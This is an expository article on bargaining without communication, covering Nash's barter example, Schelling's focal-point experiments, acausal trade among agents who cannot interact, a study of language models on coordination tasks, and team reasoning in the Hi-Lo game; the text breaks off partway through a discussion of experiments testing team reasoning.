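# Bargaining without communication: how agents who cannot negotiate might settle on the same terms

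## What it means to bargain without communicating

Bargaining without communication is the problem that two or more parties face when all of them could gain from a deal, several deals would do, and none of them can talk to the others, sign anything or watch what the others are doing. Each has to choose terms alone, and they gain if their choices match but may end up with nothing otherwise. Most of the theory grew out of ordinary bargaining, where the parties can talk. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave that kind its standard form, in which two people have a chance to collaborate "for mutual benefit in more than one way". With only one way to collaborate, there would be nothing to bargain about. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, included tacit bargaining alongside the explicit kind.

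Bargaining without communication concerns which terms to cooperate on, which is a separate question from whether to cooperate at all. The standard illustration of whether to cooperate is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Philosophers and game theorists have argued for decades about whether a rational player could cooperate in this game without a contract. The usual version has only one way to cooperate, so the question of terms doesn't arise. When there are several ways, two parties can both decide in good faith to cooperate and still fail because they prepared for different deals.

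### A swap between separate rooms

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigns a number to what each item is worth to each man. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. There are 512 ways to divide the nine items between the two men, and a fair number of these leave both better off than they started.

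Now change the story and put them in separate rooms. Each writes an exchange on a slip of paper, and a clerk carries it out only if the two slips agree. Otherwise both men keep what they have. Take just two of the possible exchanges. In both, Bill hands over the book, the whip and the bat, and Jack hands over the pen and the toy. In the "knife exchange" Jack adds his knife. In the "ball exchange" he keeps the knife and Bill adds the ball. On Nash's numbers, the gains come out as follows, with Bill's first:

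| | Jack writes "knife exchange" | Jack writes "ball exchange" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill writes "knife exchange"** | 14, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill writes "ball exchange"** | 0, 0 | 6, 7 |

This is a game in the technical sense. It consists of a set of players, a list of options for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options.

The payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences over gambles. If Jack finds the knife exactly as good as a coin toss between two other things, the knife's utility is halfway between theirs. Enough such comparisons determine the whole scale except for its zero point and its unit, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if *u* represents someone's preferences, *au* + *b* does too, for any positive *a*. Nash sets the zero point by giving the value zero to the outcome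 in which the two don't cooperate, but the unit stays arbitrary.

So Bill's 14 and Jack's 4 don't show which of them gains more. Adding the gains doesn't show which exchange is better, either. The knife exchange has the larger total, 18 against 13, but if we multiply all of Jack's numbers by ten, which doesn't change his preferences, the totals become 54 and 76 and the ball exchange is ahead. Any rule that adds up gains or compares them across people needs a conversion rate between one person's units and the other's. To settle on the same terms using such a rule, two parties who can't communicate would first have to guess the same rate.

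The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that the parties could jointly bring about. Here, that means the 512 distributions plus any lottery over them. The Pareto frontier is the set's outer edge, made up of the feasible outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If neither the ball nor the knife changes hands, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 6. This outcome falls short of the frontier because a coin toss between the ball exchange (6, 7) and an exchange in which both items change hands (12, 5) would give Bill 9 on average and still give Jack 6. Both exchanges in the table lie on the frontier. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal, in this case (0, 0).

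Lotteries are harder to use when the parties can't communicate. If Bill and Jack both see the same coin land, they can let it choose between the knife exchange and the ball exchange, and their expected gains are 10 and 5.5. If each tosses his own coin, their slips match only half the time and the expected gains drop to 5 and 2.75. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) is the fullest formal treatment of bargaining among agents who can never interact. Treutlein builds the feasible set from independent randomisation by each player and takes it to be convex, meaning that any average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. That holds when the payoffs are sums of what each player separately contributes, which many of Treutlein's results assume. It fails for Bill and Jack because their gains depend on their slips matching, so they would need a coin they can both see.

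### Why equilibrium leaves the terms open

The obvious tool for predicting what rational players do is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own. If both slips name the knife exchange, Bill would lose 14 by switching and Jack would lose 4, so that is an equilibrium. Both slips naming the ball exchange is another, for the same reason. Equilibrium reasoning therefore gives the two men a reason to name the same exchange, but no way to choose which one.

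The problem gets worse when more deals are possible. In the Nash demand game, two people divide a pie, say of ten slices. Each writes down a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to ten or less, each gets what he claimed, and if they add up to more, neither gets anything. Suppose one claims seven and the other three. The first would get nothing if he claimed eight instead, and one slice less if he claimed six. The second is in the same position with four and two. Neither can gain by changing only his own claim, so seven and three is an equilibrium. So are five and five, nine and one, and even ten and nothing, since someone facing a claim for the whole pie gets nothing whatever he writes. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly ten is an equilibrium, and if the pie could be cut into pieces of any size, there would be infinitely many.

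Some equilibria are bad for both players. If both claim all ten slices, both get nothing, yet neither can do better by changing only their own claim. In other equilibria, the players randomise. Suppose each claims three slices with probability 3/7 and seven with probability 4/7. A claim of three always fits and yields three. A claim of seven fits only when the other player claims three, so it also yields three on average. No other claim does better, so this is an equilibrium. But about one time in three, both claim seven and get nothing, and on average four of the ten slices go to waste.

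An encyclopedia article, *Game Theory*, describes it as the field's central dogma that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium. If rationality requires only this, rational players can arrive at any division of what is at stake, or at none. The same article makes the usual distinction between cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements before play, and noncooperative games, in which nothing would enforce an agreement. Nash worked on both. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes two ways to reach a single answer. The first starts from general properties that any solution ought to have and deduces that only one outcome has them all. An argument of this type produced what is now called the Nash solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The second models the negotiation itself as a noncooperative game. The first approach is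 attractive for parties who can't talk because two people who accept the same list of properties can compute the same answer separately, though it is much less clear that they would accept the same list.

### Acausal trade and updateless agents

Acausal trade has no equivalent of Bill and Jack's clerk. It is a deal between parties who cannot affect each other at all, in which each does its part because of what it infers about the other. No goods change hands, so each party has to offer something that it can do where it is and that the other cares about from afar. Treutlein describes agents who reach and enforce such a deal by simulating one another to predict what the other will do. In a closely related case, agents rely on their similarity instead. If two artificial agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as strong evidence about the other's.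 Whether any of this is sound as a theory of rational choice is part of the question of whether to cooperate, and even if it is sound, the agents would still need to settle the terms.

Treutlein gives an example adapted from Stuart Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. They are out of each other's reach, but each cares about what happens in both places. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on them in one place give him √(2*x*). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. They can do better, because the first units spent on Bob's goals in Alice's part of the world would add a lot to his utility.

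In the efficient deals that improve on this, both spend the same amount *x* on Bob's goals. (If the amounts differed, moving a little spending from the place with more to the place with less would help Bob without hurting Alice.) Alice then gets 15 − 2*x* and Bob gets 2√(2*x*). At *x* = 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob is back where he started. At *x* = 2.5, Bob gets about 4.47 and Alice is back where she started. Every value in between makes both better off. For instance, *x* = 2 gives Alice 11 and Bob 4. Alice and Bob have to settle on one deal from this continuous range without discussing it.

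Ordinary equilibrium reasoning fails differently here than it does with the pie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both spend everything on themselves, since nothing Alice does changes what Bob does. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is roughly a shared belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. But Treutlein also proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and harms none can be a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore allows cooperation, but it also allows the whole range of deals from *x* = 1.25 to *x* = 2.5.

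An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) while asking how an artificial agent should decide, and illustrated it with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent is asked to hand over the $100. On tails, a reliable predictor pays it $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, the agent can expect to end up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay and $100 if its policy is to refuse, so an updateless agent pays. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. This is useful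 to parties who can't sign a contract, but it applies equally to threats. An updateless agent may carry out a threat that harms itself if being the kind of agent that does so would usually have deterred the other side.

### What silence takes away

People who can talk can often find terms without guessing. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each round of delay shrinks the pie to a fraction *d* of its size. Whoever proposes needs to offer only as much as the other could get by refusing and proposing in the next round. If a proposer's share is *x*, refusing is worth *dx*, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). With *d* at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent and the other about 47. The argument rules out every other division, but every step of it relies on the parties being able to refuse and make a counter-offer,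 which silent parties cannot do.

They also lose a source of information. Nash assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which is more realistic when they can talk, since people reveal a lot by what they turn down. A party that hears nothing has to work out what the other wants, what the other expects if there is no deal, and which rule the other will use to choose among the deals, while the other tries to work out the same things about it. Treutlein points out that one can't simply form beliefs about the other side first and then choose, because those beliefs concern a choice that the other side is making partly in response to one's own. This circularity is one reason for the interest in focal points, options that stand out enough for each party to expect the other to expect them.

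Agents who cannot communicate also cannot repair a mismatch. Two people who each claim six slices of a ten-slice pie get nothing, though their claims exceed the pie by only two slices. If they could talk for a minute, one or both would give way. But the size of the loss depends on the game. Suppose that Alice and Bob each act on the terms they like best, so that Alice spends only 1.25 on Bob's goals and Bob keeps 2.5 for himself. Alice ends up with 11.25 and Bob with about 3.82. Both do better than they would alone, and the loss is slight, since an efficient deal that gave Alice the same amount would have given Bob about 3.87. Where contributions simply add up, then, some disagreement over terms may do little harm.

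That result assumes that both still do their part. If Bob's willingness depends on Alice meeting his terms, and he infers that she will fall short, he may spend all 5 units on himself. If Alice infers this, they are back at 10 and 3.16, even though *x* = 2 is still available, and neither can suggest it.

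## Schelling's guessing games and the evidence on focal points

When neither side can propose terms, their situation may still suggest some to both. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, since she will go wherever she predicts he will. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such an option a focal point. Each person can use it to judge "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

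### Puzzles with a common goal

Schelling tried a series of puzzles on what he calls an unscientific sample, usually about forty people. The respondents win if their answers match and get nothing if they don't.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 7, just ahead of 100 | 37 of 41 circled 7, 100 or 13 |
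| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if you all agree | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into piles A and B, as your partner will | 50–50 | 36 of 41 |
| Meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged | Grand Central Station, at the information booth | More than half |

The only right answer to each of these puzzles is the one other people give, yet the respondents did far better than chance. Two people drawn from Schelling's sample would have ticked the same square at least one time in three, compared with one time in sixteen if they had ticked at random. In the New York puzzle he also asked for the time of the meeting, and nearly everyone chose noon. He concedes that Grand Central may have been a popular choice because he found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut.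 What stands out depends, in his words, on "time and place and who the people are".

An option also has to be the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people a map and asked where two parachutists should meet if each had a copy but neither knew where the other had landed. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house, so any two of them would have met. The four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. When he drew many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads.

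### When the players want different matches

Schelling then changed the prizes so that the players preferred different matches. If both said heads, A would get $3 and B $2; if both said tails, A would get $2 and B $3. Sixteen of the 22 As and 15 of the 22 Bs chose heads. Given what the As did, a B could expect $1.45 from saying heads and only $0.82 from saying tails, so the Bs who accepted the smaller prize chose well. Schelling says that the players did substantially better than at random, which seems generous, since an A and a B drawn from his sample would have matched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. With equal prizes, the figure was 75 per cent, so his data suggest that a conflict of interest weakens a focal point.

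Alphabetical order was a more reliable focal point. Three players, named A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of the 12 As, 10 of the 12 Bs and 14 of the 16 Cs wrote ABC. At those rates, about 55 per cent of trios would have succeeded, compared with one in 36 if players had chosen orders at random. The Cs chose ABC most often, although it gave them the smallest prize. Schelling's explanation is that a disadvantaged player accepts an unfavourable option because he knows the others will expect him to. Even if C dislikes ABC, he has no other order to propose and no way to communicate one.

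The $100 division is the demand game from the previous section, with dollars in place of slices. Any split is an equilibrium, but 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50. Of the other four, one claimed $49 and another claimed $49.99.

Schelling thinks people settle on half each because it is mathematically simple, rather than because it looks fair. He tested this with a tax problem in which A earns $100 a year, B earns $150, and together they owe $25. Each writes down what he will pay, and if the two amounts fall short of $25, each has to pay the full $25 himself. This is the same as collecting $25 from both and letting them divide a refund of $25, so if people liked equal splits, they should pay $12.50 each. Instead, 7 of the 10 people with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher one settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending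 habits, the incomes were as relevant as before but no longer stood out, and most people went back to an equal split.

In another game, someone loses $16, another person finds it, and the house will confiscate the money unless their written claims are compatible. Before they write, a mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen respondents followed this suggestion, even though it was not binding and the amounts were arbitrarily rounded.

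Focal points can also favour the player who knows less. In one version of the parachute problem, A knew where B had landed, but B didn't know where A was. Nearly all the As walked the whole way to B, since B's position was the only place both could identify.

These games had between 6 and about 22 people in each role, which is enough to show that matching is possible but too few to show much about how reliable it is or how people do it.

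### What makes an option stand out

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways an option could draw people to it. An option has primary salience for someone if it is the one that comes to mind, because she likes it or for any other reason. It has secondary salience if she chooses it because she expects it to have primary salience for the other player. With Schelling salience, a player looks for a rule that would lead to a match if both players used it, and follows it, rather than relying on what anyone would choose spontaneously. This is a form of team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" and does her part of the answer.

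To separate these, Mehta and colleagues let one group answer each question freely and rewarded another group for matching. Geurts (2015) gives the results in the slides for a talk:

| Question | Free answers | Answers when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2% | Rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
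| Any colour | Blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | Red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% |

The flower result fits either explanation, since the rose was also the favourite. The number result is harder to explain by secondary salience. People who correctly predicted the free answers would have written 7, but most of those trying to match wrote other numbers, and 40 per cent wrote 1. Choosing the smallest number leaves only one answer, whereas people can like a number for many reasons. The switch from blue to red is also evidence against secondary salience, but it is weaker, because red was close enough to blue in the free answers that people might have thought it was the favourite.

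A later experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) added a third instruction. Around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered multiple-choice questions by picking freely, guessing what a randomly assigned partner would choose, or trying to coordinate with that partner. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, report the scores on an index that multiplies the chance that two random participants agree by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. In Amsterdam the averages were 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham they were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18.

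In Amsterdam, people who tried to coordinate seem to have done something other than guess what their partner would pick. In Nottingham, guessing alone would account for most of the improvement. The two groups answered different questions, so it is hard to say whether the questions or the people explain the different results. People can probably do both, and use whichever looks more promising.

Both explanations take the list of options as given. The economist Michael Bacharach suggested that a player's options depend on how he describes the situation. Someone who sees Schelling's map as a set of houses and crossroads can choose "the house" or "some crossroads". If the map has one house and ten crossroads, two players who both choose "the house" are certain to meet, while two who both choose "some crossroads" meet one time in ten. Someone who doesn't distinguish houses from crossroads can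 only choose "some place on the map".

Each player then has to consider what the other is likely to notice. Suppose there are ten blocks, two red and eight blue, and one of the blue blocks has a faint scratch that only a fraction *v* of people notice. If everyone who notices the scratch picks that block, each of them matches with probability *v*. If everyone ignores it and picks a red block, they match half the time. For those who notice it, the scratch is the better guide only if *v* is more than one half. A unique feature can therefore be a poor focal point if it is too easy to miss.

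### What small differences in prizes do

Later researchers replicated and extended Schelling's results for games with a common goal (reviewed in *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*). His claim that the same method works when players prefer to match on different options has found less support. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested it in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one of their games, people imagined that they were playing with a random University of Chicago student and chose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. One version paid both players equally and another did not. Salient labels produced frequent matches when payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when payoffs were even slightly unequal. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019) that, in the most extreme cases, a difference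 of two per cent made players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

Crawford and colleagues use level-k thinking, in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead, to explain how players could match less often than they would by choosing at random. A level-0 player tends to choose whatever would pay him best. A level-1 player assumes that his partner is at level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player assumes that his partner is at level 1, and so on. Suppose that each player gets $102 if they match on his favourite option and $100 if they match on the other's. If a level-0 partner chooses his own favourite with probability *p*, giving way is worth 100*p* on average and insisting is worth 102(1 − *p*). A level-1 player should then give way if *p* is more than about 0.505.

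Two level-1 players will therefore both give way, and each ends up at the other's favourite. Two level-2 players each expect the other to give way, so both insist and also fail to match. Players match only if their levels lead one to give way and the other to insist, and the labels have no effect. If the larger prize is $200 instead, a level-1 player gives way only if *p* is more than two-thirds. The same people can thus switch from giving way to insisting as the difference between the prizes grows, which would help explain why the pattern of failures in the experiment varied with that difference.

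Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes led more people to choose the salient label when the payoffs were symmetric. When the payoffs were asymmetric, larger prizes made no difference, and players matched about as often as the level-k model predicts. Van Elten and Penczynski (2018, cited in Isoni and colleagues) found that players used more level-k reasoning in games with a conflict of interest and more team reasoning in games without one.

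But the level-k account also predicts too little coordination. Isoni and colleagues describe two games by Faillo and colleagues (2017), in which players had to match on one of three options with no useful labels. In both games, a match on the first option paid (10, 9) and a match on the second paid (9, 10). A match on the third paid (9, 8) in one game and (9, 9) in the other. Only 5.6 per cent of players chose the third option when it paid (9, 8), but 69 per cent chose it when it paid (9, 9). The level-k model predicts that nobody above level 0 would choose it in either game.

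The players' choice of (9, 9) is also slightly wasteful, since either of the other two outcomes would give one player 10 and the other 9. But two players who chose at random between those two outcomes would match half the time and average 4.75 each, so it is worth giving up one unit for an option that both can identify. Parties who can't communicate may therefore have a reason to choose terms that fall short of the Pareto frontier.

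### Claiming things instead of matching labels

In these experiments, the players had to name the same thing. Most bargaining is about who gets what, so Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, had players claim valuable objects on a table. In a later experiment by the same researchers, each player has a base on a nine-by-nine grid, and two discs lie on the table. The players claim discs without communicating. Each gets the value of whatever he claims, unless both claim the same disc, in which case neither gets anything. In some games, one disc is closer to each base. The distance doesn't affect the payoffs, but it suggests that each player should take the nearer disc. In the control games, both discs are the same distance from both bases.

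The 2013 experiment found that such cues were powerful focal points. Players coordinated significantly more often with them than without, even when they wanted different outcomes, although that conflict still reduced their success. This result supports Schelling more than the skyscraper game does. One reason may be that both players can follow the rule "take what's nearer to you", whereas a building's fame doesn't indicate who should get the better deal. The table also lets people leave some of the surplus unclaimed, as cautious bargainers often do.

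In 2019 Isoni and colleagues asked whether people did badly in conflicts because the experimenters had made the conflict so obvious. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side, so the researchers varied what players knew. In one condition both players knew all the payoffs, in another each knew only his own, and in a third neither knew any exact payoffs. The researchers expected players with less information to attend more to the cues, and predicted that those who knew no exact payoffs would do as well as players with no conflict.

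The results didn't support this. Players who knew only their own payoffs did, if anything, slightly worse than players who knew that they had a conflict. They paid attention to which disc was worth more to them, although their partner couldn't see this, so it couldn't help them coordinate. Players who knew no exact payoffs got more help from the cues, but still coordinated less than people who had no conflict. This is a problem for acausal trade, where a party would normally know its own goals much better than the other's. To follow a focal point, it would have to ignore some of what it knows, which people in the laboratory find difficult.

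### Strangers who share no culture

In all these experiments the players had a lot in common. Choosing heads over tails, A over B, or Grand Central at noon doesn't help parties who don't share coins, an alphabet or a city. Even $1,000,000 stands out only to people who count in tens. The appeal of equality can also depend on culture. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) recruited over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, for a game with two very unequal equilibria and an equal one that paid slightly less in total. They found that players' strategies varied with their culture.

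Language models offer a partial test of what happens when parties have learned in different ways what stands out. In January 2026, Aharon and colleagues gave Bardsley's questions to more than 20 models and based their main analysis on open-weight ones, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss. The pooled models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the researchers shuffled the list. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then matched one another about as often as people did, scoring 2.86 against 2.88 on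 the index, but on a different answer, so a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match it. More reasoning didn't reliably help. These models learned from human writing, so parties with less in common might well do worse.

Some of Schelling's focal points would work even without a shared culture. Any two parties that can count could settle on the number 1, and any two looking at the same map could see that it has only one river. Mathematical focal points are less reliable than they seem, though they are the obvious ones for strangers to try. Schelling notes that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but only someone trained in mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Even two mathematicians could choose differently, because one might pick the point farthest from the area's edges or the centre of the smallest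 circle that encloses it. Formal bargaining solutions could also serve as focal points, but there are several to choose from.

Symmetry helps if the parties are in exactly the same position. In the $100 game, a rule that treats both players alike and wastes nothing has to give them $50 each, and players need no shared culture to work this out. Once their positions differ, equality has more than one meaning. In Schelling's tax problem, A and B could pay equal amounts ($12.50 each) or equal shares of their incomes ($10 and $15). B could also pay all $25, which would leave their incomes as nearly equal as possible.

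All three of those answers compare dollars with dollars, but utilities have no common unit, so "equal gains" has no fixed meaning for them. With Nash's numbers for Bill and Jack, the ball exchange looks much more equal (6 and 7) than the knife exchange (14 and 4). Multiplying Jack's numbers by three changes the gains to 6 and 21 for the ball exchange and 14 and 12 for the knife exchange, which makes the knife exchange look more equal.

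People who share a currency tend to compare their shares in money. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues between 1979 and 1982, summarised by Isoni and colleagues, pairs could make offers and bargained over lotteries. Suppose that two players divide 100 tickets, one of which will win, and that the prize is $20 if the first player holds it and $5 if the second does. Splitting the tickets equally would give them the same chance of winning, while 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the second would give each expected winnings of $4. Agreements tended to lean towards equal expected winnings. Two parties with no common currency couldn't work out what that division would be.

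## The Hi-Lo game and team reasoning

In the Hi-Lo game, Bill and Jack are again in separate rooms, but this time they want exactly the same thing. Each writes "High" or "Low" on a slip. Each gets 10 if both write High, 1 if both write Low, and nothing if the slips differ. When experimenters give the two options neutral labels, the overwhelming majority of people choose the one with the higher payoff, as Gold and Sugden report in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007). Yet standard game theory can't explain why High is the right choice.

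### Why best replies don't lead to High

Suppose Bill thinks that Jack will write High with probability *p*. High is then worth 10*p* to Bill and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so he should write High if *p* is more than 1/11. But Bill can't work out *p* from what he knows, which is only that Jack is rational and will make the best reply to whatever he expects from Bill. Jack will write High if he thinks there is more than a 1/11 chance that Bill will. What Jack expects from Bill depends on what he thinks Bill expects from him, and so on without end. If each man expects High, and expects the other to expect it, their beliefs are consistent. The same is true with Low in place of High, and two men who held those beliefs would both write Low without making any mistake by the theory's standards.

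Bill knows nothing about Jack's choice, but he can't infer from Jack's being rational that High and Low are equally likely, because that estimate describes someone who picks at random. If Bill did use it, High would be worth 5 to him and Low only 0.5, so he would write High. Jack can follow the same argument, and if Bill knows this, he should be certain that Jack will write High, which contradicts the estimate. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem in 1988 by adding a principle called payoff dominance, under which rational players reject any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other equilibrium. This principle gives the right answer, but it assumes that rational players reject the worse equilibrium, which is what needed explaining.

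Making the players care about each other doesn't help either. If Bill and Jack both want the largest total, a match on High is worth 20 to each of them and a match on Low is worth 2, so they are still playing Hi-Lo. A dislike of inequality changes nothing, since they always get equal amounts. A wish to return kindness doesn't help, because when both write Low, each is doing as much for the other as he can, given what the other wrote.

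Gold and Sugden find the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. In their example, two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the player he exploits gets 0. If both players care only about the average of their two payoffs, the outcome is worth 8 to each of them when both cooperate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one cooperates. Neither wants to exploit the other any more, but each should cooperate only if he thinks there is more than one chance in four that the other will. Caring about the average has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo.

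### Asking what "we" should do

In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?" and then does his part of the answer. The idea goes back to David Hodgson, who in 1967 was the first to use the Hi-Lo game, in an argument about utilitarianism. Gold and Sugden present it as an inference. Bill belongs to a group, in this case himself and Jack. It is common knowledge that each member identifies with the group, meaning that he thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It is also common knowledge that each member wants to maximise the same payoff function, *U*, and that one combination of actions gives a higher *U* than any other. Bill concludes that he should do his part of that combination.

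In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to write High. Bill concludes "I should write High", without the condition "if Jack does", so the regress never starts.

Some theorists doubt that team reasoning is reasoning at all. Gold and Sugden answer that individual reasoning is the same inference applied to a group of one, so anyone who accepts it for individuals has no obvious reason to reject it for pairs. The economist Ken Binmore has called the case for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, so he thinks someone who cooperates must want something that the stated payoffs leave out. Gold and Sugden reply that the stated payoffs describe what each player wants as a separate agent, and that a player who thinks as part of a team is pursuing something else.

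That dispute matters less for Hi-Lo, where High is the best reply to High and nobody has to sacrifice anything. Bill and Jack's barter is like Hi-Lo in this respect, but Alice and Bob's acausal trade is more like the prisoner's dilemma. Each of them does better by spending everything on their own goals whatever the other does, so team reasoning can recommend a deal to them only if Binmore is wrong.

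### When the other player may not see a team

Common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group is a strong assumption. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, argued that people have some tendency to reason as members of teams, which allows that some people don't. As Gold and Sugden describe his theory, people don't choose whether to think in terms of "we". The situation either prompts them to or doesn't, much as someone looking at an ambiguous drawing sees either a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo nearly always prompts this thinking, but the prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably because a player may notice first that the other could double-cross him.

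Suppose that each player identifies with the group with probability *ω*, independently of the other, and that those who do identify know *ω*. They then look for the best instructions to give to whoever turns out to be on the team, taking as given what everyone else will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone else defects. Let *C* be the value to the team if both players cooperate, *D* the value if both defect, and *F* the value if only one cooperates. Telling team members to cooperate is then worth

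*ω*²*C* + 2*ω*(1 − *ω*)*F* + (1 − *ω*)²*D*

and telling them to defect is worth *D*. If *F* is less than *D*, cooperating is better only when *ω* is more than 2(*D* − *F*)/(*C* + *D* − 2*F*). With Gold and Sugden's numbers (*C* = 8, *D* = 6, *F* = 5), the threshold is one half. Hi-Lo is more forgiving. Even if everyone who doesn't identify with the group wrote Low, it would be worth telling team members to write High once *ω* passed 2/11.

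This fits the fact that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money. But if two defectors got 4 each instead of 6, the team would do better with one cooperator (an average of 5) than with none. An uncomfortable consequence of Bacharach's theory is that a team reasoner should then cooperate even if he were almost certain that the other player would exploit him.

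Robert Sugden's 2003 version avoids this by adding a condition of assurance. A player who endorses team reasoning will do his part only if he has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept the same objective and have endorsed the same way of reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it only once enough of them have ratified. Sugden presents team reasoning as a way of reasoning that many people in fact accept, without claiming that everyone rationally ought to endorse it.

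Gold and Sugden suggest that assurance could come from public promises or from long experience of a practice, such as giving directions to strangers who ask. Parties who have never met and can't communicate have neither. Bacharach's *ω* is also hard for them to estimate, because a player is supposed to judge it from how the situation strikes him, and the same situation may strike two very different agents differently.

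Close similarity between the players could give them the missing reason to choose the better option. *Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) lists social projection, the idea that people expect others to choose as they do, among the leading explanations of how people coordinate in symmetric games. If Bill thinks that Jack will write whatever he writes, he is in effect choosing between 10 and 1, and can prefer 10 without reasoning as part of a team. Acausal trade between near-copies relies on this kind of inference. It is of little help to parties in different positions, for whom "the same choice" may have no clear meaning.

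### Experiments on how people do it

The main rival to team reasoning is level-k thinking, which Crawford and colleagues used to explain the failures to match in their skyscraper game. In its usual form, level-0 players pick at random instead of going for the largest payoff, and each higher level replies to the level just below. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, each level replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. Against someone who picks at random, High is worth 5 on average and Low is worth 0.5, so a level-1 player writes High, and so do players at every higher level. The theory therefore explains Hi-Lo just as well as team reasoning does, though it has to assume that some players are naive or that some believe others are.

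*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tests cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning using games in which the two lead to different choices. In a typical game, players choose among five options. Matching on any of four pays each player 10, and matching on the fifth pays each player 9. The labels differ, but not in any way people can easily put into words. Against a random partner, each 10 is worth 2 on average and the 9 is worth 1.8, so a level-1 player picks one of the 10s, as do players at higher levels. A team reasoner notices that two players who each pick a 10 will match only a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5, and so picks the 9, which both can find because it is the only option of its kind.

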